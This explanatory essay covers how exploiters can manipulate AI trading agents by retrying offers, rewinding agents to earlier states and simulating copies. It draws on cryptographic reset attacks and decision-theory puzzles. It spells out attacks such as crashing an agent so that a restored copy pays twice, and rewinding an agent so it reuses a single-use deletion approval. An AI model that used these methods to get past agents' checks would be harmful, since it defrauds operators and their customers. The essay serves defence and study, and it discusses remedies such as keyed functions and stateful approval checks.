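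An operator can work out rough limits from one of their formulas. If the agent refused a share q of offers in all n tries, the share it would refuse in all of a larger number k of tries is between q^(k/n) and q. Suppose the agent refused 90% of a large set of test offers in all 16 tries. After 1,000 tries, the share still unaccepted could be from 0.14% to 90%.

Using all the success counts narrows the range, though sometimes only slightly. Singh and Singh used Brown and colleagues' data to calculate how well 16 tries per problem would have predicted the failure rate after 1,000. In four sets of results, the highest possible failure rate was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. With 64 tries per problem, the range for the two sets of competition mathematics results shrank to about 3%. In one set of school mathematics problems, the beta method understated the remaining failures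 by a factor of at least 85, according to one method of estimating the true rates. The data comes from older Llama 3 models, but the limit is mathematical, so it applies to newer models too.

Jones and colleagues study a different case, in which people send many different requests and the operator wants to know how risky the worst one is. They measured how likely each test request was to produce an undesirable output, then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. An operator could use the same approach to estimate how often an agent would accept a bad offer under the most effective of many thousands of phrasings. A factor of ten is a wide margin for the operator, because it could be the difference between an exploiter needing 50 tries and needing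 500.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reaches rare outputs in stages. It starts with a few hundred samples, finds a threshold that roughly the most extreme tenth pass, then concentrates on cases beyond that threshold before raising it again. A one-in-a-million output is about six stages away, so the method needs far fewer samples than random sampling would. The researchers applied it to excessively long and repetitive answers. Applying it to repeated offers would require a way to measure how close each refusal came to acceptance.

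For a single important offer, the operator may not need to forecast the agent's response. Trying 1,000 times would cost the operator about $5.40 at the invented prices used earlier for questioning a copy.

### Deciding by majority vote

One defence is to have the model consider each offer several times and accept only if most of the answers are yes. With five independent draws, the chance of a majority for acceptance is

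10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Acceptance rate of one draw | Acceptance rate of a majority of five | Average tries with one draw | Average tries with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.008% | 50 | about 12,900 |
| 10% | 0.86% | 10 | 117 |
| 30% | 16% | 3.3 | 6.1 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 70% | 84% | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The vote works best against offers that the agent rarely accepts. In the pricing example, 1,000 tries give an even chance of a sale at $136 without the vote, but only at about $116 with it. The four extra draws would cost the operator about two cents per offer at the invented prices.

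If an agent accepts a bad offer more than 50% of the time, a majority vote among its copies helps the exploiter, because it makes acceptance even more likely. GPT-OSS-120B took the same losing deal in every test of the bargaining game, so a vote among its copies would not have changed the result.

An average acceptance rate can hide this problem. If an agent accepts 10% of bad offers, it may accept each of them one time in ten, or it may always accept one in ten and refuse the rest. Voting is very effective in the first case and useless in the second. Most agents will be somewhere between. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of N votes that are correct as

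p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

where p is here the probability that one vote is correct and ρ is the correlation between votes. If ρ is 0.5, five votes still have 60% of the variance of a single vote, and no number of votes can reduce it below half.

*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows how to check in advance whether voting will help. The operator runs the model twice on each of a set of test cases with known answers. If the share of cases with exactly one right answer is more than double the share with two wrong answers, a majority vote of three is guaranteed to be more accurate on average than a single answer. Suppose the model is right twice on 87% of cases, right once on 10% and wrong twice on 3%. Its accuracy is 92% with one answer and must be between 93.3% and 96.5% with three votes.

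Liu tested voting on yes-or-no judgments of whether two questions mean the same thing and whether a sentence answers a question. In two held-out tests at a high temperature, three votes improved accuracy by 3.2 and 4.7 percentage points. But in one test, a Qwen model at a temperature of 0.2 gave differing answers on only about 0.6% of cases, so voting could have raised its accuracy by at most about half a percentage point.

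But an exploiter looks for offers that the agent accepts more than half the time, and voting may make those easier to exploit even as it improves average accuracy on a random test set. The operator could instead require all five draws to accept. An offer that a single draw accepts 70% of the time would then succeed only 17% of the time, and one with a 10% acceptance rate only once in 100,000 tries. But a good offer that a single draw accepts 90% of the time would be rejected 41% of the time, and an honest customer may then go to another shop instead of trying again as an exploiter would.

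## Rewinding an agent: what cryptography learned from devices that can be reset

An exploiter who retries in fresh sessions has to start the conversation over each time. Suppose a deal takes ten messages, the agent replies favourably to each one half the time, and one bad reply ruins the deal. He needs an average of 2,046 messages if he starts over after every bad reply, but only 20 if he can rewind the agent to the moment before it.

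Cryptographers have found that rewinding can also extract a well-protected secret, which ordinary conversations can't do. They studied it because an opponent can easily reset some of the devices they design. The usual example is a smart card, whose chip holds a secret key and proves to a door or a cash machine that the card is genuine. In *Identification Protocols Secure Against Reset Attacks*, Bellare, Fischlin and colleagues describe an opponent who gets hold of such a card. Secure hardware may stop him from reading the key, but he can disconnect the battery, which returns the card to an initial state, and then run it from that state as often as he likes. He may also be able to crash a device so that it resumes from an earlier point.

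A card that repeats its state may also repeat its random numbers, since producing new ones can be too demanding for a small device. *Resettably-Sound Zero-Knowledge and its Applications* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) notes that the device can't coordinate its separate runs and may not even detect all of them. A stateless agent is in much the same position.

### Two answers from one random number

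An identification scheme by Claus Schnorr shows why repeated random numbers are dangerous. The card has a secret number x and a public key X = gˣ, where g is a number that everyone knows. All the calculations use remainders, so g, X and the size of the system are public, but nobody knows a fast way to work out x from X on an ordinary computer when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. To identify itself to a verifier, such as the door, the card goes through these steps:

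1. The card picks a random number r and sends gʳ.
2. The verifier sends a random number c, called the challenge.
3. The card replies with s = r + cx mod q, which is the remainder when r + cx is divided by a public number q.
4. The verifier checks that gˢ equals gʳ × Xᶜ.

In a small example, q is 11, x is 7 and g is 2. We replace each power of g with its remainder on division by 23, so X is 13, the remainder of 2⁷ = 128. The card picks r = 3 and sends 2³ = 8. If the challenge is 2, the card computes 3 + 2 × 7 = 17 and replies with 6, the remainder on division by 11. The verifier accepts because 2⁶ and 8 × 13² both leave a remainder of 18 on division by 23.

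The reply doesn't reveal x because r hides it. The same reply could come from a secret of 1 with an r of 4, or a secret of 2 with an r of 2. (With numbers this small, the verifier could find r by trying all eleven possibilities, but a real system has far too many to try.) Watching more sessions doesn't help, since every session adds another unknown r.

Now suppose an opponent resets the card to the moment after it sent 8, and sends the challenge 5. The card still has r = 3, so it replies with 3 + 35 = 38, or 5. The opponent knows that

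6 = r + 2x mod 11

5 = r + 5x mod 11

Subtracting one equation from the other removes r and leaves

x = (6 − 5)/(2 − 5) = 1/(−3) = 7 mod 11

The division works because −3 × 7 = −21, which is 1 more than −22, a multiple of 11. A single reset is enough to let the opponent impersonate the card whenever he wants, however large the numbers are.

This weakness comes from the property that makes the scheme convincing. Anyone who can answer two different challenges after sending the same first message can do this subtraction himself, so he must effectively know x. Deng and Lin's *Resettable Zero Knowledge in the Bare Public-Key Model under Standard Assumption* lists the same property among the requirements for a family of efficient protocols.

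Bellare and colleagues show that resetting breaks every identification scheme based on a proof of knowledge. In defining such a proof, cryptographers normally say that the prover, the party proving the claim, "knows" a secret if a program that can reset the prover could extract it. An opponent who can reset a real card can run that program and extract the card's secret.

### Zero knowledge

An impostor who doesn't know x can prepare for one challenge by working backwards. Suppose he guesses that the challenge will be 4 and decides to reply with 1. He calculates that the first message must be 18, because 2¹ and 18 × 13⁴ both leave a remainder of 2. If the verifier sends any challenge other than 4, he fails.

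But he can write down the conversation 18, 4, 1 without talking to anyone, and it passes the check. If he picks the challenge and reply at random each time, his invented conversations look exactly like genuine ones. So a verifier that chooses its challenges at random learns nothing about x from a genuine conversation, because the verifier could have invented one just like it.

A proof is zero knowledge if, for every efficient strategy the verifier might follow, a program called a simulator can, without communicating with the prover, produce conversations that no efficient test can distinguish from real ones. The verifier therefore learns only that the claim is true. Kilian, Petrank and Richardson explain in *On Concurrent and Resettable Zero-Knowledge Proofs for NP* that the simulator can "back up" the verifier to an earlier point and send it a different message. In the original definition,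 the verifier cannot do this to the prover.

In 2000, Canetti, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali defined a proof as resettable zero knowledge if it remains zero knowledge even when the verifier can reset the prover and make it reuse the same random numbers. In Barak and colleagues' version of the definition, the prover receives several fixed strings of random numbers, and the verifier can run many sessions with each. The verifier can base its messages on everything it has seen so far, while the prover acts in each session as if it were the only one. A simulator must still be able to imitate the result. Micali and Reyzin (2001), in *Min-Round Resettable Zero-Knowledge In The Public-Key Model*, called this the strongest notion of zero knowledge so far.

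The definition also covers an opponent who deals with many copies at once. Canetti and colleagues proved that a verifier who can reset the prover gains nothing by running sessions simultaneously instead of one after another. They also showed that, under standard assumptions, resettable zero-knowledge proofs exist for every claim with a short proof that a computer can check quickly.

Ordinary proofs of knowledge still fail despite these results, because the usual definition gives the extracting program the same power as an opponent who can reset the prover. Barak and colleagues solved this by letting the program read the prover's code as well. An opponent who can reset a card but not look inside it then has less power than the program, so the card can prove knowledge of a secret without revealing it.

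### Protecting a card that has no memory

A card can't avoid the attack on Schnorr's scheme by remembering which random numbers it has used, because a reset erases that memory. Bellare and colleagues describe a remedy that doesn't need this memory. The card stores a second secret key, which stays the same after a reset, and uses it in a keyed function. This function always gives the same output for the same input, but its outputs look random to anyone without the key.

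The verifier also has to commit to its challenge before it sees the card's first message. Kilian and colleagues compare a commitment to a sealed envelope, because the receiver can't read what is inside until the sender opens it, and the sender can't change it in the meantime. Applied to Schnorr's scheme, the remedy works like this:

1. The verifier picks a challenge c and sends it in a sealed envelope.
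2. The card puts the sealed envelope through its keyed function to get r, and sends gʳ.
3. The verifier opens the envelope.
4. The card checks that c is the challenge that was sealed in it. If so, it replies with s = r + cx, and otherwise it stops.

Suppose the opponent seals the challenge 2, the keyed function gives r = 3, and the card replies with 6 as before. If he then resets the card to the moment after it sent 8 and claims that his challenge was 5, the envelope doesn't match and the card stops. If he instead goes back to the beginning and seals a 5, the new envelope gives a different r, perhaps 9, and the card replies with 9 + 35 = 44, which reduces to 0. He now has two equations with three unknowns, which is no better than watching two ordinary sessions. If he repeats everything exactly, he gets the same answer again.

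The card needs both the envelope and the keyed function. Without an envelope, the opponent could change the challenge after seeing gʳ. With an envelope but no keyed function, he could seal a 2, reset the card, seal a 5 and get two replies with the same r.

Bellare and colleagues prove that resets barely help an opponent as long as the tools are sound. His chance of impersonating the card is at most the sum of his chance of doing so without resets, his chance of breaking the commitment, and his chance of telling the keyed function from a random one, multiplied by the number of messages he sends to the card.

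They also give a simpler scheme, in which the verifier sends a long random challenge and the card signs it. The scheme withstands resets if the signature depends only on the card's key and the challenge, with no random number that a reset could repeat. An opponent who cannot forge signatures can only collect them for challenges he picks and hope that the real verifier later sends one of those. If he collects a billion signatures and there are 2¹²⁸ possible challenges, his chance is about 3 in 10³⁰.

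This guarantee assumes the opponent no longer has access to the card when he tries to impersonate it. If he still has access, he can pass the verifier's challenge to the card and send back the reply. Bellare and colleagues treat that case separately, since an opponent who only relays messages between a real card and a real verifier hasn't broken the identification scheme.

### Resetting the verifier

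Resets can also help a prover deceive the verifier. Suppose a door's random numbers are fixed, so it always sends the challenge 4 after a reset. An impostor learns this on his first attempt. He then resets the door, sends the 18 he calculated earlier, receives the 4 and replies with 1.

Cryptographers call a protocol resettably sound if even a prover who can reset the verifier has only a negligible chance of convincing it of a false claim. The remedy again uses a keyed function. Deng and Lin describe a verifier that applies the function to all the messages so far and uses the result as its next message. A cheating prover who changes his first message therefore gets a new challenge that he hasn't prepared for.

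He can still keep trying first messages until he gets the challenge he prepared for. In the small example this takes 11 tries on average, because there are 11 possible challenges. With 2¹²⁸ possible challenges, nobody could make enough tries.

Barak and colleagues also found a limit to this protection. The verifier has a fixed amount of randomness but can be reset any number of times. After enough sessions, its behaviour has revealed almost all of that randomness, and an opponent with unlimited computing power could nearly predict what it will do next. Resettably sound zero-knowledge protocols for difficult claims are therefore secure only against opponents with limited computing power. In *Simultaneous Resettability from One-Way Functions*, Chung, Ostrovsky and colleagues study the harder problem of protecting both sides when each can reset the other.

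### Restored virtual machines

The same weakness later turned up in ordinary software. A virtual machine is a computer simulated by a program on another computer. Its owner can save a snapshot, a complete copy of its state including its memory, and restart from it later. If a program in the virtual machine has already prepared random numbers when the owner saves the snapshot, it may reuse them after every restart.

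Ristenpart and Yilek (2010), in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, tested this on the web browsers of the time. To set up a secure connection, a browser usually picked a secret number and sent it encrypted to the website, and both sides used it to calculate the keys for the rest of the connection. The researchers loaded a browser, saved a snapshot and visited one of their two websites. They then restored the snapshot, visited the other site and compared the secret numbers. They did this three times for each browser.

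On Windows and Ubuntu, Firefox always sent both sites the same number unless the user moved the mouse enough after the restart to supply new randomness. Chrome did the same on Ubuntu if it had visited a secure site before the snapshot. On Windows, Chrome, Internet Explorer and Safari sometimes sent the same number twice to one site, but never to both sites. If a dishonest website received the same number as the user's bank, its owner could have read the user's banking session by intercepting the traffic.

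The users most exposed to this attack were those who browsed in a virtual machine as an extra precaution. Security experts had recommended this because restoring a clean snapshot removes any malicious software picked up while browsing.

Ristenpart and Yilek also extracted the secret signing key of a web server running Apache. The server's signature scheme needs a new random number for each message, and anyone who sees two different messages signed with the same number can calculate the key, much as in the Schnorr example. An attacker who has the key can impersonate the website.

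Their remedy, which they call hedging, resembles the one for smart cards. Before a program uses a random number, it combines the number with the message, the keys and its other inputs in a keyed function. This does no harm if the random number is good, and if a restart has repeated the number, a different message still produces a different result. Ristenpart and Yilek added hedging to OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, and found that it hardly slowed the library. Programs can't simply rely on the operating system for new randomness, because a restart resets the operating system too. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) reports cases in which Linux produced exactly the same random bits each time it resumed from one snapshot.

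### Why an agent that trades can't keep its secret

An exploiter who can rewind an AI agent is like the opponent with a stolen card. He can return to any point in a conversation, try different messages and compare the agent's replies, and the agent can't tell that he has rewound it. He usually wants to learn the agent's reservation price or its rule for accepting offers.

The defenses used in smart cards protect this kind of secret poorly. An operator could use a keyed function to fix the agent's random choices, so that rewinding it and repeating a message always gets the same reply. But the exploiter can send a different message, such as a slightly lower offer, which the agent also has to answer.

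A card can prove that it holds x without revealing x because everyone knows in advance how a successful proof will end, so a simulator can invent the conversation. A simulator can't do the same for a trading agent. Without the shop's minimum price of $70, it can't predict whether the agent will accept $68.75, so the agent's real answer gives the exploiter new information.

Better cryptography doesn't solve this. A buyer and a seller can use a protocol in which each enters a private limit and learns only whether a deal is possible. *Resettably Secure Computation*, by Goyal and Sahai, extended the study of resets from proofs to joint calculations of this general type. Even if such a protocol hides everything except the yes or no, a buyer who can reset the seller can enter a different limit each time and get a truthful answer. He can halve the range with each run, as he would with a copy, and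 find the seller's limit without breaking the protocol.

An agent's checks are also easier to beat by luck than cryptographic ones, which rely on enormous numbers to make guessing hopeless. Suppose an agent receives 100 invoices from a supplier, 30 of them false, and checks ten at random. If the supplier can rewind the agent and it picks the same sample each time, he can find out which ten it checks and put the false invoices elsewhere. The operator could use the verifier's remedy and derive the sample from a secret key and the invoices themselves, so that any change to the invoices produces a new sample. But all 30 false invoices would still escape the check 2.3% of the time, so the supplier would need only 44 tries on average. Checking 20 invoices would raise that to about 3,300 tries, and if the agent checked all 100, no false invoice could escape the check.

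### Payments that happen twice

A reset creates another problem for an agent that acts in the world, because the restored agent may repeat a payment it has no memory of making. A smart card can repeat its proof harmlessly as long as it protects its secret, since the proof has no lasting effect.

An outsider may be able to rewind an agent without access to the operator's systems. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number and pays. It then contacts a service to confirm receipt, but Bob controls the service and returns a malformed response that crashes the agent. The software that runs the agent automatically restores it to its state before the payment. The agent pays again with a new reference number, so the bank treats the request as a new transaction and Bob receives $1,000 in total. He can crash the agent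 again to get another $500.

Bob gets paid twice only because the agent generates a new random reference number for the second payment. If it had repeated the original number, the bank would have recognised the duplicate. The opponent with the smart card, by contrast, needs the card to use the same random number twice.

In March 2026, Zheng and colleagues tested this with the coding agent Claude Code, running on the language model Qwen3-32B and connected to a simulated bank. The agent made a duplicate payment in all 10 trials in which they restored it and in none of the 10 trials without a restoration. Although the test was small, it is fairly safe to conclude that the true rate of duplicate payments after a restoration in this set-up is above 74%. But the researchers deliberately restored the agent to a point just before the payment, so the test doesn't show how often restored agents pay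 twice in normal use.

An operator might prevent this particular fraud as cryptographers would, by calculating a value instead of drawing it at random. If ordinary software derived the reference number from the invoice number, a restored agent would send the same reference again, even if the model worded the rest of its request differently. The bank would also have to reject repeated references, as the simulated bank did.

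Zheng and colleagues describe a different attack, in which a dishonest employee is allowed to rewind the agent. He asks it to delete a customer's data, and the agent gets a single-use approval from a manager and deletes the data. The employee then restores the agent to its state just after it received the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. The agent still has the approval and no record of using it.

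Whether a reused approval works depends on the server that receives it. A stateless check only verifies that the manager's signature is genuine, and the reused approval passed it in both of two trials. A stateful check also compares the approval with a list of those already used, and it rejected every reuse. Two trials are very few, but the result hardly depends on chance, because a server that keeps no record can't tell the first use of a valid approval from the second. A keyed function can protect a card's secret without any memory, but enforcing a rule that something may happen only once requires a record that the reset doesn't erase.

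Both attacks carry some risk for the exploiter. Bob is the named recipient of both payments, and anyone who compares them with the invoices will find one payment too many. The employee leaves a record of approval to delete Alice's data and a record that someone else's data was deleted. But each payment looks normal by itself, and the mismatched deletion shows up only when somebody compares the approval and deletion records.

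Users have reported similar accidents that involved no attacker. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 products for building or running agents and found reports of problems such as emails sent twice and customers charged repeatedly. None of the products guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that, in five agent systems, restoring a saved state correctly did not make it safe for the agent to continue from there.

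Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a program that would sit between the agent and the services it uses and record every irreversible action. After the agent was restored to an earlier state, a second language model would compare each new request with this record. If the request meant the same as an earlier one, the program would return the old response without repeating the action. If the request differed in an important detail, such as the recipient, the program would block it until the agent's operator explicitly started a new branch of the work. The program would also warn the agent before it reused a spent approval.

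ACRFence has not been built, so nobody knows how often the second model would make mistakes. It might mistake a genuine second payment to Bob for a repeat and leave him unpaid. An exploiter might also find a way to make a repeated payment look new, and if he can get a copy of the second model, he can practise on it first.

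## Whether an agent should be predictable or random

An agent that plays rock-paper-scissors has to be unpredictable. If an exploiter can simulate it exactly, including its source of randomness, he can see when it is about to play rock and respond with paper. At $1 a game, he wins $100 in 100 games. If the agent draws each move at random at the moment of play, studying a copy doesn't help him, and he breaks even on average.

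In a purchase, the same randomness hurts the agent. If it accepts a bad offer only 2% of the time, someone who makes that offer 100 times has an 87% chance of getting it accepted at least once. An agent that never changes its answer will refuse all 100 times if it refuses once.

The difference is how much a failed attempt costs the exploiter. In rock-paper-scissors he pays $1 for every wrong guess, so his losses cancel out his wins. In a purchase, a refused offer costs him so little that the gain from one acceptance can cover dozens of refusals. Randomness therefore protects an agent when the exploiter profits from predicting its next move, but harms it when he needs only one rare acceptance and can keep trying at little cost.

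An agent also has no reason to hide its behaviour if it has a response that is safe even when everybody knows it. Refusing every price below cost is safe in this way, but no move in rock-paper-scissors is, because each one loses to another. Some jobs involve both kinds of decision. An agent that checks a sample of a supplier's invoices should choose the sample unpredictably but reject every false invoice it finds.

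### When predictability earns trust

Customers may be more willing to deal with an agent if they can check beforehand what it will do. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies this with simulation games, in which one player can give up a fixed amount of her payoff to learn exactly what the other will do, including the results of any random choices. She then picks her best response.

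*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, who will invest it through his robot, which could be any program that acts for him. The robot either cooperates and splits the profit with Alice, or defects and steals her money. The table shows Alice's gain and then Bob's, in thousands of dollars.

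| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts Bob | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice can't check the robot, Bob does best with one that defects. Alice expects this and walks out, so neither earns anything.

Now suppose she can pay $2,000 to see exactly what the robot will do. If she always checked, Bob would always send an honest robot. But then she could save the $2,000 by trusting him blindly, and he would be tempted to cheat again. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only their own behaviour, both of them vary what they do. If Bob sends a defecting robot with probability q, Alice earns, in thousands:

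trusting blindly: 20(1 − q) − 100q

checking first: 20(1 − q) − 2

These are equal when q is 2%. An honest robot always earns Bob $20,000, and a dishonest one earns him $100,000 whenever Alice doesn't check, so he is indifferent between them if she skips the check 20% of the time. On average, Alice earns $17,600 and Bob $20,000. It is still an equilibrium for Bob to cheat and Alice to walk out, so simulation makes trust possible but does not guarantee it.

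If checking cost $1,000 instead, Bob would cheat only 1% of the time, but Alice would still check 80% of the time. Kovařík and colleagues show that, in general, as long as the cost of simulation stays between certain breakpoints, changing it affects how the simulated player behaves but not how often the other player simulates.

The 2023 paper proves that cheap enough simulation can make both players better off whenever the only obstacle to cooperation is that the simulated player can't make a binding promise. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum, and so is haggling over a price once both sides are certain to make a deal.

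Simulation can also hurt the player who uses it. In one of their examples, the simulator can end up with a payoff of 1 instead of 2 because the other player, knowing that she will simulate, chooses an action that leaves her no better reply. A shop could do something similar by giving its agent a fixed minimum price of $95. A buyer who values the item at $100 and learns from a copy of the agent that it never goes lower gains nothing by haggling.

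When cooperation depends on a secret, both players can lose if one can simulate the other. Suppose two partners can earn 100 each from a business. One of them then puts his share in an account with a four-letter password. The other ends up with 200 if she guesses the password and −999 if she guesses wrong. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so she doesn't try. But if she can simulate her partner exactly, she will learn the password and take the money. He expects this, so he never starts the business with her.

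Two agents can also build trust by watching simulations of each other. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik and colleagues give both players a device that shows them a simulation of their own encounter. The simulated players watch a further simulation, and so on until the device fails to start another, which happens 1% of the time. Each player cooperates unless a simulation shows the other cheating. A player gains from cheating only in the real encounter, but it can't tell whether it is real and is much more likely to be in a simulation. Cheating there would only spoil the cooperation it hopes for in reality.

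This arrangement is mathematically equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly, so agents with no shared past can get some of the benefits of a long relationship. They can also get the drawbacks. For example, one agent could demand to be allowed to cheat in every tenth round and threaten to stop cooperating if the other agent objects.

All these results assume that the simulated agent is the one that later acts. Bob could share an honest robot's code and then use a different robot, and a shop could let customers test a generous agent but then deploy a stingy one.

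### Learning only the probabilities

Someone with a copy of a language-model agent can learn how often it accepts an offer, but usually can't know for certain whether it will accept the next time. The 2024 paper by Kovařík and colleagues deals with this case, in which simulation reveals only the probabilities.

The timing of an agent's random choice matters. Suppose Bob has three robots, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, and he picks one at random before the game. Alice can simulate the one he picked and beat it. If he instead uses a single robot that picks its move at random during the game, she learns only that each move has a one-in-three chance. An operator who chooses his agent's bargaining style at random when he deploys it is in the same position as Bob with three robots, because anyone who copies the agent afterwards can find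 out which style he chose.

In the trust game, this kind of randomness removes the benefit of simulation. If the robot cooperates with probability p, Alice will still trust it as long as she doesn't expect to lose money:

20p − 100(1 − p) ≥ 0, so p ≥ 100/120 = 83.3%

At that rate Bob earns about $33,300 whenever Alice trusts him, compared with $20,000 from a fully honest robot, and she earns nothing on average. She would need a rate of 85% to recover the $2,000 she spent on simulating. But once she has spent it, she can't get it back by walking out, so Bob has no reason to go above 83.3%. Alice can foresee this, so she doesn't simulate. Bob then has no reason to send an honest robot, so Alice walks out.

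Kovařík and colleagues prove that in any game where the simulated player sees the other player's choice before acting, learning the probabilities can't create an equilibrium that is better for both players. The trust game is such a game because the robot can steal the money only after Alice has handed it over.

The result changes if Alice can trust Bob partially. Suppose she can secretly register her business somewhere with higher taxes and safer banks. Both then earn 10 if the robot cooperates, and if it defects she loses 25 and Bob gains 25. The robot can't tell which arrangement she has chosen. Full trust is at least as good for her as partial trust when

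20p − 100(1 − p) ≥ 10p − 25(1 − p)

This simplifies to 10p ≥ 75(1 − p), so p has to be at least 75/85, or 88.2%. (The paper prints the fraction as (100 − 25)/(20 − 10), which would be 7.5, but the 88.3% it gives as the answer is nearly right.)

If Bob's robot cooperates 88.2% of the time and Alice trusts it fully, Bob earns about $29,400. If the robot cooperated any less often, Alice would switch to partial trust and Bob would earn only about $11,800, so he doesn't lower the rate further. Alice earns about $5,900 before the cost of simulating, which gives her a reason to simulate.

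In the resulting equilibrium, Bob sends the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects the other 8%. Alice simulates the robot about 31% of the time and otherwise partially trusts Bob without simulating. On average, she earns about $3,400 and he earns about $17,200. Bob's unpredictability leaves them both with less than they earned when Alice could predict the robot exactly.

Customers who pay a shop first and rely on its agent for refunds are in a similar position to Alice. A customer who can test a copy of the agent and sees it grant every valid refund has a good reason to buy. If it grants only most of them, he may spend less or go elsewhere, even if the refusals come from ordinary sampling and the shop never intended to cheat anyone.

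Learning the probabilities also helps both players in some other games. In some of these, the players must settle on one of several ways to cooperate before the question of trust arises. Others involve secrets such as the password. If Bob draws his password at random, Alice can learn how he picks passwords without learning the one he picked. Kovařík and colleagues use this to construct games in which simulating probabilities helps both players but exact simulation doesn't. They also prove that deciding whether simulation helps is NP-hard in general, so a simple rule for every game is unlikely.

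### The two-box offer

Someone who can predict an agent may be able to profit from it even if the agent's prices and preferences are consistent. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two closed boxes for $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. The day before, the seller predicted his choice and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her predictions are right 75% of the time.

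The box he buys therefore contains money only 25% of the time. It is worth $0.75 on average, and the seller makes $0.25 per sale.

Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that causal decision theory, probably the most popular account of rational choice among those that disagree about such cases, still recommends buying. It tells the buyer to judge each option by what it would cause, and nothing he does now can change what the seller put in the boxes yesterday. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. Then

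chance of money in box 1 = p₀ + p₂

chance of money in box 2 = p₀ + p₁

Since p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, these two chances add up to 1 + p₀. At least one box must then have at least a 50% chance of containing $3, so buying it appears to gain the buyer at least $1.50 − $1 = $0.50 on average. Once he has paid, he will agree with the seller that his box is probably empty, because his choice is evidence of what she predicted. Under evidential decision theory, the main rival, the buyer takes that evidence into account before choosing and buys neither box.

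The seller can profit with any accuracy above 50%, not just 75%, if she adjusts the prize. At 60%, she could put in $2.20 instead of $3. The buyer would still expect to gain at least $0.10, and she would make $0.12 per sale on average. If she had a copy of the buyer's agent and it picked the same box in 60% of sessions, she could reach that accuracy without knowing how it reasons.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she lets the buyer pay $0.20 to cancel the offer. He foresees that he will buy a box the next day and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He could have turned down both offers and lost nothing.

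### Replies to the two-box argument

Defenders of causal decision theory can answer that a rational buyer would be unpredictable. If he tosses a coin and the seller can't foresee the result, she is right only half the time, and he gains $0.50 on average if she still puts $3 in the box. But orthodox causal decision theory never requires the coin toss, and a buyer running a deterministic program can't be unpredictable to someone who has the code. People also find it hard to be unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost.

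A seller who can see the buyer toss a coin could respond by emptying both boxes. Tossing the coin would then cause the buyer to lose his dollar, so causal decision theory would tell him to choose without tossing it. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a seller who sees the toss no less realistic than one who predicts the buyer's choice. Seeing an AI agent randomize seems harder, since an outsider can learn from a copy that the agent's choices vary but can't watch the deployed agent randomize.

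In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz denies that causal decision theory, properly understood, recommends buying a box. In the version he prefers, an option must still look best at the moment the buyer chooses it. Neither box meets this condition, because as soon as the buyer leans towards one, he has reason to think the money is in the other. Declining doesn't meet it either, because a buyer who is going to decline should expect both boxes to be full. So the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, the buyer profits on average and has no reason to pay on Monday. If she can, Schwarz accepts that no choice is stable, though he thinks not buying is intuitively better than buying.

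Schwarz finds a related case by Dmitri Gallow more troubling. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box the agent will end up with, $100 in the next one and a $100 debt in the third. If the agent keeps its box, it misses a gain of $40 after the fee. If it swaps, it pays $60 to get rid of a $100 debt. Causal decision theory therefore recommends swapping either way. But when the predictor is always right, an agent that swaps ends up with an empty box and loses $60, while one that keeps its box breaks even.

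Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider changing the theory. If the buyer evaluates whole plans instead of single choices, he won't pay on Monday, but he will still buy a box when that is the only offer. If he considers several possible probabilities and judges each box by the worst of them, he buys neither. Similarly, Solomon argues in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* that a causal decision theorist who dislikes risk can play safe in a closely related puzzle.

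An agent that follows evidential decision theory avoids the two-box loss, but it isn't safe in general. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) describes a sequence of choices in which evidential decision theory predictably does worse than causal decision theory. He points out that for almost any pair of theories, there are cases in which one of them earns more on average.

An operator can protect his agent without settling this dispute. He can offer the boxes to a copy and see whether it buys one, then instruct the agent not to buy anything whose contents depend on a prediction of what it will buy. The seller makes nothing from an agent that always declines, even though it is perfectly predictable.

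### Answers fixed by a secret key

The keyed functions that protect smart cards against resets give an operator an option between a predictable agent and a random one. He can make the agent's answer depend on a secret key and the terms of the offer:

1. Ordinary software reduces the customer's message to standard terms, such as the item, the quantity and the price.
2. The software puts those terms through the keyed function, which returns a number between 0 and 1.
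3. The agent uses this number instead of a fresh random draw. If it would accept an offer 2% of the time, it accepts when the number is below 0.02.

The same offer now always gets the same answer, so an exploiter who makes it 100 times has a 2% chance of success instead of 87%. By testing a copy without the key, he can learn that about 2% of such offers succeed, but not which ones. In the terms of simulation games, he can learn the agent's probabilities but not its actual move.

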